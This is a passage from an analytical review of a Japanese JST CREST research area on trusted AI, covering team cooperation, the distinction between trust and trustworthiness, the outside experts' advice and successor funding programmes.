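There seem to be opportunities for teams to use each other's work. Shimada's team predicts students' grades with a transformer and uses the model's "attention" (the weight it gives to each part of its input) to work out which study habits matter. Takeuchi's team has built a test for whether an image transformer's attention patterns are statistically significant or just noise. It is unclear whether the test can be adapted to study records, but if it can, it would help teachers check whether these patterns are real before using them to advise students.

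The pandemic probably isn't the whole explanation, because other CREST areas have had similar feedback. At mid-term, JST's experts "strongly" hoped for more cooperation in Eto's area, especially between the teams doing basic AI research and those applying AI. They also asked for more interaction within the mathematics area.

The way JST funds the teams may be part of the problem. Each team has its own budget, milestones and evaluation, so a principal investigator who spends a month helping another team has less to show at the next review. Aizawa could have offset this with money for joint projects, but the area's small reserve was meant for spreading results and working with outside organisations. Group discussions cost little, but they may not be enough to change what the teams spend their time on.

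### Site visits held online

The experts were also unhappy that site visits were still online, which they saw as a leftover from the pandemic. Aizawa's reason was the advisers' busy schedules. The experts didn't reject this reason, but they asked Aizawa to weigh attendance against the benefits of visiting in person and to adjust the format where appropriate.

The experts praised the 26 site visits made in Eto's area by mid-term, but they also wanted the advisers to attend more of the area's events. That concern is fair, and advisers who can't come in person could still help by joining by video.

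How much an adviser misses on a video call depends on the project. Shimizu's team works on statistical methods and publishes its code, so an adviser can learn most of what matters from a screen. Mori's team builds robots that guide a person's hand, and it's hard to judge how that guidance feels without trying it. Visitors to a lab can also talk to the junior researchers without the principal investigator listening, which would be a good way to find out why the groups inside some teams weren't working together. The advisers already travel to the residential meetings, so a few in-person visits to the teams with hardware to show would not add a huge burden.

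## The criticism over the meaning of trust, and the advice for later work

The outside experts' main conceptual criticism was that some people in the area still assumed that a better-performing AI was automatically a trusted one. In their report for JST, they credit Aizawa with pushing hard against this view, but find that it persists in a few places and ask Aizawa to keep working on it. They don't name the teams.

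The mistake is tempting because an engineer can measure and improve accuracy without leaving the lab. Trust depends on what somebody else thinks.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The area adopted a distinction between the "trustor", the person who trusts, and the "trustee", the AI they trust, from Fukushima, a fellow at CRDS, JST's in-house strategy centre. Aizawa explains to JST that trustworthiness consists of qualities of the AI that data can back up objectively, while trust is a person's subjective judgment, which people often make without any evidence.

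Either of the two can therefore be present without the other, as Yamada's work on chest X-rays illustrates. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a doctor reads 1,000 X-rays with an AI and would misread 100 of them without it.

| Accuracy of the AI | What the doctor does | X-rays read wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Trusts it too much and always accepts its answer | 200 |
| 85% | Trusts it too much and always accepts its answer | 150 |
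| 95% | Trusts it too little and always ignores it | 100 |
| 98% | Trusts it too little and always ignores it | 100 |

The trusting doctor would do better without the AI, even after engineers raise its accuracy from 80% to 85%. The sceptical doctor gains nothing from a very good AI, however much it improves. Real doctors are rarely this extreme, but milder versions of both errors are easy to imagine. Performance matters, since nobody should trust an AI that is usually wrong, but the doctor also has to know how good the AI is.

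Yamada's team has written equations for over- and under-trust, how much people rely on an AI, and the resulting performance. Aizawa calls this the world's first formal framework for correcting a person's level of trust.

### From the advisers' complaint to the evaluation

In November 2023, the advisers complained that some projects had not shown what they meant by "trusted AI", even though every applicant had to define the term. Either some of the definitions were weak from the start or the teams had stopped paying attention to them.

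According to the summary Aizawa gave JST, the advisers also wanted the area as a whole to take a position, with someone telling every project what the final outcome should look like and what "our" trusted AI is. They thought the teams should see it as their job to make the idea concrete and spread it. They also warned that computer scientists and humanities scholars have different backgrounds and vocabularies, and suggested events to bring them together.

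JST already had relevant material. In the summer of 2021, two years before the advisers' complaint, CRDS held fifteen seminars on trust research, each with a different speaker. Its staff wrote afterwards that technology alone can't produce trust, which also depends on people's feelings and on institutions such as law and insurance.

The mixed groups of principal investigators and advisers discussed the question at two area meetings in 2024. In the first session, some teams talked only about the performance an AI should have, so people were arguing about different things. Aizawa brought in the trustor-trustee distinction to clear this up, and many teams found it easy to accept. Outside specialists also covered AI governance policy and guidelines for AI quality at a special session.

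Aizawa reports that teams that had aimed only at quality assurance, or "reliability", are now starting to make "trustworthiness" their central goal. This is progress, but perhaps less than it sounds, because the area's own definition still treats trustworthiness as a property of the AI. A team could add fairness and privacy to its requirements and call the result trustworthiness without studying any users.

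The discussions did not produce a common definition of trust either. Aizawa's summary groups the teams under four headings, which the outside experts later praised, but these describe what the teams work on more than what they mean by trust. Aizawa points out that the requirements depend on the application. In Shimada's work on education, for example, an analysis has to be prompt, convincing and adaptable, while Takeuchi's team wants to guarantee that an AI's discoveries are real. This is a sensible reason to avoid a single definition, but the advisers still did not get the statement they had asked for.

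By the time of the area evaluation, the outside experts thought the confusion had lessened but not disappeared. They called the area's focus on the trusting person new and difficult, which is fair. Their evidence for the improvement is hard to judge because their description of the problem closely follows Aizawa's, and neither document gives the number of teams with the wrong idea before or after the discussions.

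### When performance decides whether people trust a system

In the report to JST, Aizawa agrees that trusting an AI is very different from the AI meeting the requirements that make it worth trusting, but does not think that teams can always separate the two. In social infrastructure they are closely connected, and trust sometimes depends mainly on performance.

Takamaeda's landslide monitor, which Aizawa classifies as infrastructure, is a plausible example. Most residents will never look at it. The officials who use it will mostly care whether it detects moving slopes, and a clever interface won't make up for missing one.

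This is a good argument for letting some teams concentrate on performance, but it doesn't justify the assumption that the experts criticised, because Aizawa says only that performance is sometimes the main factor. Even with infrastructure, people have to find out how well the system performs. If residents don't know that a landslide warning is usually right, they may stay at home.

Aizawa also argues that trust no longer has to rest on complete understanding. Scientists used to trust a model's predictions largely because a person could explain them, but with AI they increasingly accept models of complicated things that nobody can fully explain. If Aizawa is right, trust has to rest on something else, such as test results and a clear account of where the system fails.

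### What the outside experts advised

The experts advised JST on communication, expertise and partners. They rarely said who should act on the advice, so the second column of the table is an inference based on who could.

| Advice | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Explain how to build trusted AI and what the technology does, with the definition of trust, the conditions of use, the limits of any guarantee and the precautions users should take | Aizawa and the teams, for an audience of researchers, policy practitioners and the public |
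| Seek advice from specialists in AI quality assurance, research ethics and causal inference | Aizawa |
| Seek advice from sociologists, company researchers and policy practitioners who use technology to change society | Aizawa |
| Consider working with programmes at RISTEX, JST's institute for science and society, to improve public acceptance | Aizawa and JST |
| Consider working with large US technology companies and the AI Alliance, an international group that promotes open AI development | Aizawa, JST and the teams |
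| Organise and join workshops at well-known international conferences | Aizawa and the teams |

The advice on communication is the most valuable because it is a practical answer to the confusion about trust. The experts gave it because the area's name attracts attention and the subject influences government policy. It would also help the doctor with the X-rays, who can only trust the AI the right amount if someone explains what it can't do. A useful statement might be that the AI was tested on adults at three hospitals, misses one small tumour in twenty, and should not be used on children. For SYNTHETIQ VISION, Echizen's detector, the statement would include the missing error rates and the kinds of fake video the team tested.

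The advice on expertise calls for a smaller change. One adviser, Hironori Washizaki, is a software engineer, another comes from the telecommunications company NTT, and the communications lawyer also works on policy. The 2024 special session had already brought in people who knew about AI quality and governance. The experts seem to want more of this kind of expertise regularly. Sociology is the clearer gap, since none of the twelve advisers is a sociologist.

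The area already had some contact with RISTEX, too. Fukushima had proposed a seminar on earlier trust research for three JST programmes: this area, its PRESTO counterpart, and RISTEX's programme on digital social trust. The RISTEX programme would be a natural partner because it leans towards the humanities and social sciences. According to JST, it selected eleven projects between fiscal 2023 and 2025.

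Aizawa's failed search for a partner through the US National Science Foundation, which the experts don't mention, suggests that working with American companies could be much harder. A company is a different kind of partner from a government funding body, though, and might well be interested in work such as fake-media detection. But the experts don't explain what either side would contribute, so their advice to work with big tech isn't much of a plan. Aizawa had a more concrete lead in Canada, where the research organisation CIFAR was considering cooperation with JST on AI.

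Four of the teams organised workshop sessions at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference in May 2024, on computational social science, human-in-the-loop AI, trust in interaction design, and AI and democracy. Ito's team had also run three international workshops on democracy and AI. The experts were therefore mostly asking for this kind of activity to move to bigger international venues, where more researchers from other countries would see it.

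### Aizawa's advice for future objectives

Aizawa's report to JST also ends with advice, but on what Japan should fund next. The natural audience for this advice is the science ministry and JST. The outside experts did not make these recommendations.

Because Japan does not lead the world in AI, Aizawa says the first task is to train people who can do strong basic research and compete internationally. Funders should not demand results from them too quickly. AI research has also spread across so many subjects that a single research area can't cover some of the problems, so new objectives should pay more attention to the balance between areas and include ways to make them cooperate.

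This is reasonable advice, although a ministry may find it hard to be as patient as the supervisor recommends. The subject changed completely within two years of the area's launch, and the outside experts wanted the teams to keep changing their plans. Patience presumably means giving people time to do good work while letting them change what they work on. The call for cooperation between areas is also a little awkward, because the twelve teams within this area were not cooperating enough.

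### JST's new area on humans and AI

The obvious place to look for the effects of the evaluation is a newer CREST area on coexistence and collaboration between people and AI. Its first projects started in October 2025, under Kiyoshi Izumi of the University of Tokyo. In the call for proposals, JST's *Creation of Interdisciplinary System Foundation for a Symbiotic and Collaborative Society* (2025), Izumi sets out three themes:

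- how people and AI can live together safely and develop together;
- how different AIs can work with each other;
- how groups of people and AIs can work together on social problems.

The budget ceiling and the maximum length of a project are the same as in Aizawa's area.

Parts of the call resemble what the experts wanted from Aizawa's area. It recommends that teams include humanities and social science researchers from the application stage, and it covers the risk that people who depend on AI will think less for themselves. In briefing slides for JST dated April 14, 2025, Izumi also tells applicants that they can revise their goals at the mid-term evaluation because AI is developing so quickly.

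But a resemblance isn't evidence of influence. Anyone planning an AI programme in 2025 would have known that AI was moving fast, and Aizawa's area had already asked for mixed teams in 2020. Neither the call nor the slides mention the earlier area or its evaluation, and neither does MEXT's short English summary of the objective, *Realization of a safe and comfortable society*.

The timing also suggests that the evaluation did not shape the new objective. Aizawa's report for the evaluation dates from February 2025, and by March 9, JST (2025) had announced that the ministry had decided on the objective, along with five others. The ministry probably did not design it in those few weeks. CRDS's own project on the subject seems a likelier influence. In March 2025, CRDS published a report on a seminar and workshop about technology for a society of humans and AI. The evaluation could still have affected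 details of Izumi's call, which came later, but no document found so far shows that it did.

There is much better evidence of continuity in the people. JST's *Symbiotic AI Interdisciplinary System* lists six projects from 2025, and three of their leaders have ties to Aizawa's area:

- Daisuke Bekki of Ochanomizu University led a group in Inui's team.
- Kazutoshi Sasahara of the Institute of Science Tokyo led a group in Echizen's team, and Echizen is now a collaborator on Sasahara's project.
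- Kazunori Terada of Gifu University organised the 2024 conference session on trust together with Yamada.

In Bekki's case, some of the technology carried over as well. Inui's annual report to JST for fiscal 2024 describes how Bekki's group combined lightblue, a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence, with an automatic theorem prover to build a system that can work out whether one sentence follows from another. In *The Nexus of Human-LLM Interaction*, Bekki describes plans to use an improved version in the new project to check the reasoning of language models and to reward them in training when it is valid. Possible uses include fact-checking and reviewing contracts. The project runs until March 2031.

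This does not show that the evaluation led to the new area. Researchers apply for new grants when their current ones are running out, and Japan has a limited number of specialists in trust and AI. Bekki would have had good reasons to apply regardless of what the experts had written about Aizawa's area.

The old distinction between trust and trustworthiness will matter in the new area too. Sasahara's project, for instance, aims to use AI to estimate and adjust how ready people are to trust. This could protect people from fake news, but an AI that can make people more trusting is dangerous if it doesn't deserve their trust. The distinction also matters in the accompanying PRESTO area. In its call, JST (2026) asks for ways to ensure that an AI's answers to medical or legal questions are reliable, and also for AI that responds to people's anxieties. A system that only responded to anxieties could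 reassure patients while giving them bad advice.

The new area is also seeking joint proposals with French researchers again, after Aizawa's area selected none of the eight it received. In an advance notice, *科学技術振興機構（ＪＳＴ）の戦略的創造研究推進事業 2026 年度研究提案募集に関するお知らせ* (2026), JST invites Japanese-French teams to apply to Izumi's area and one other.

### JST's 2026 survey of AI risk research

In February 2026, JST published a CRDS survey of research on AI risks. The survey covers both CREST areas but does not cite the evaluations. It describes Echizen's project as the first full-scale attempt to deal with fakes, and traces the work back to a 2018 CRDS proposal. It also lists Sasahara's new project and the RISTEX programme on trust.

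CRDS makes some familiar recommendations, including flexible programmes, international cooperation and a bigger role for the humanities and social sciences, but it bases them on the general state of AI research in Japan and applies them to the whole field. It also expects independent certification bodies to help users tell safe AI systems from shoddy or malicious ones. Most people will never be able to test an AI system themselves, so a reliable certificate may be the best way for them to know how much to trust it.

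Aizawa's plea for patience was about AI in general, where Japan's position is weaker than in research on AI risks. In its survey, CRDS gives Japan its top mark for basic research on AI risks but sees no notable activity in applied research and development, though it thinks both are improving. The bigger problem in this field seems to be getting good research into use, although CRDS wants more basic research as well.
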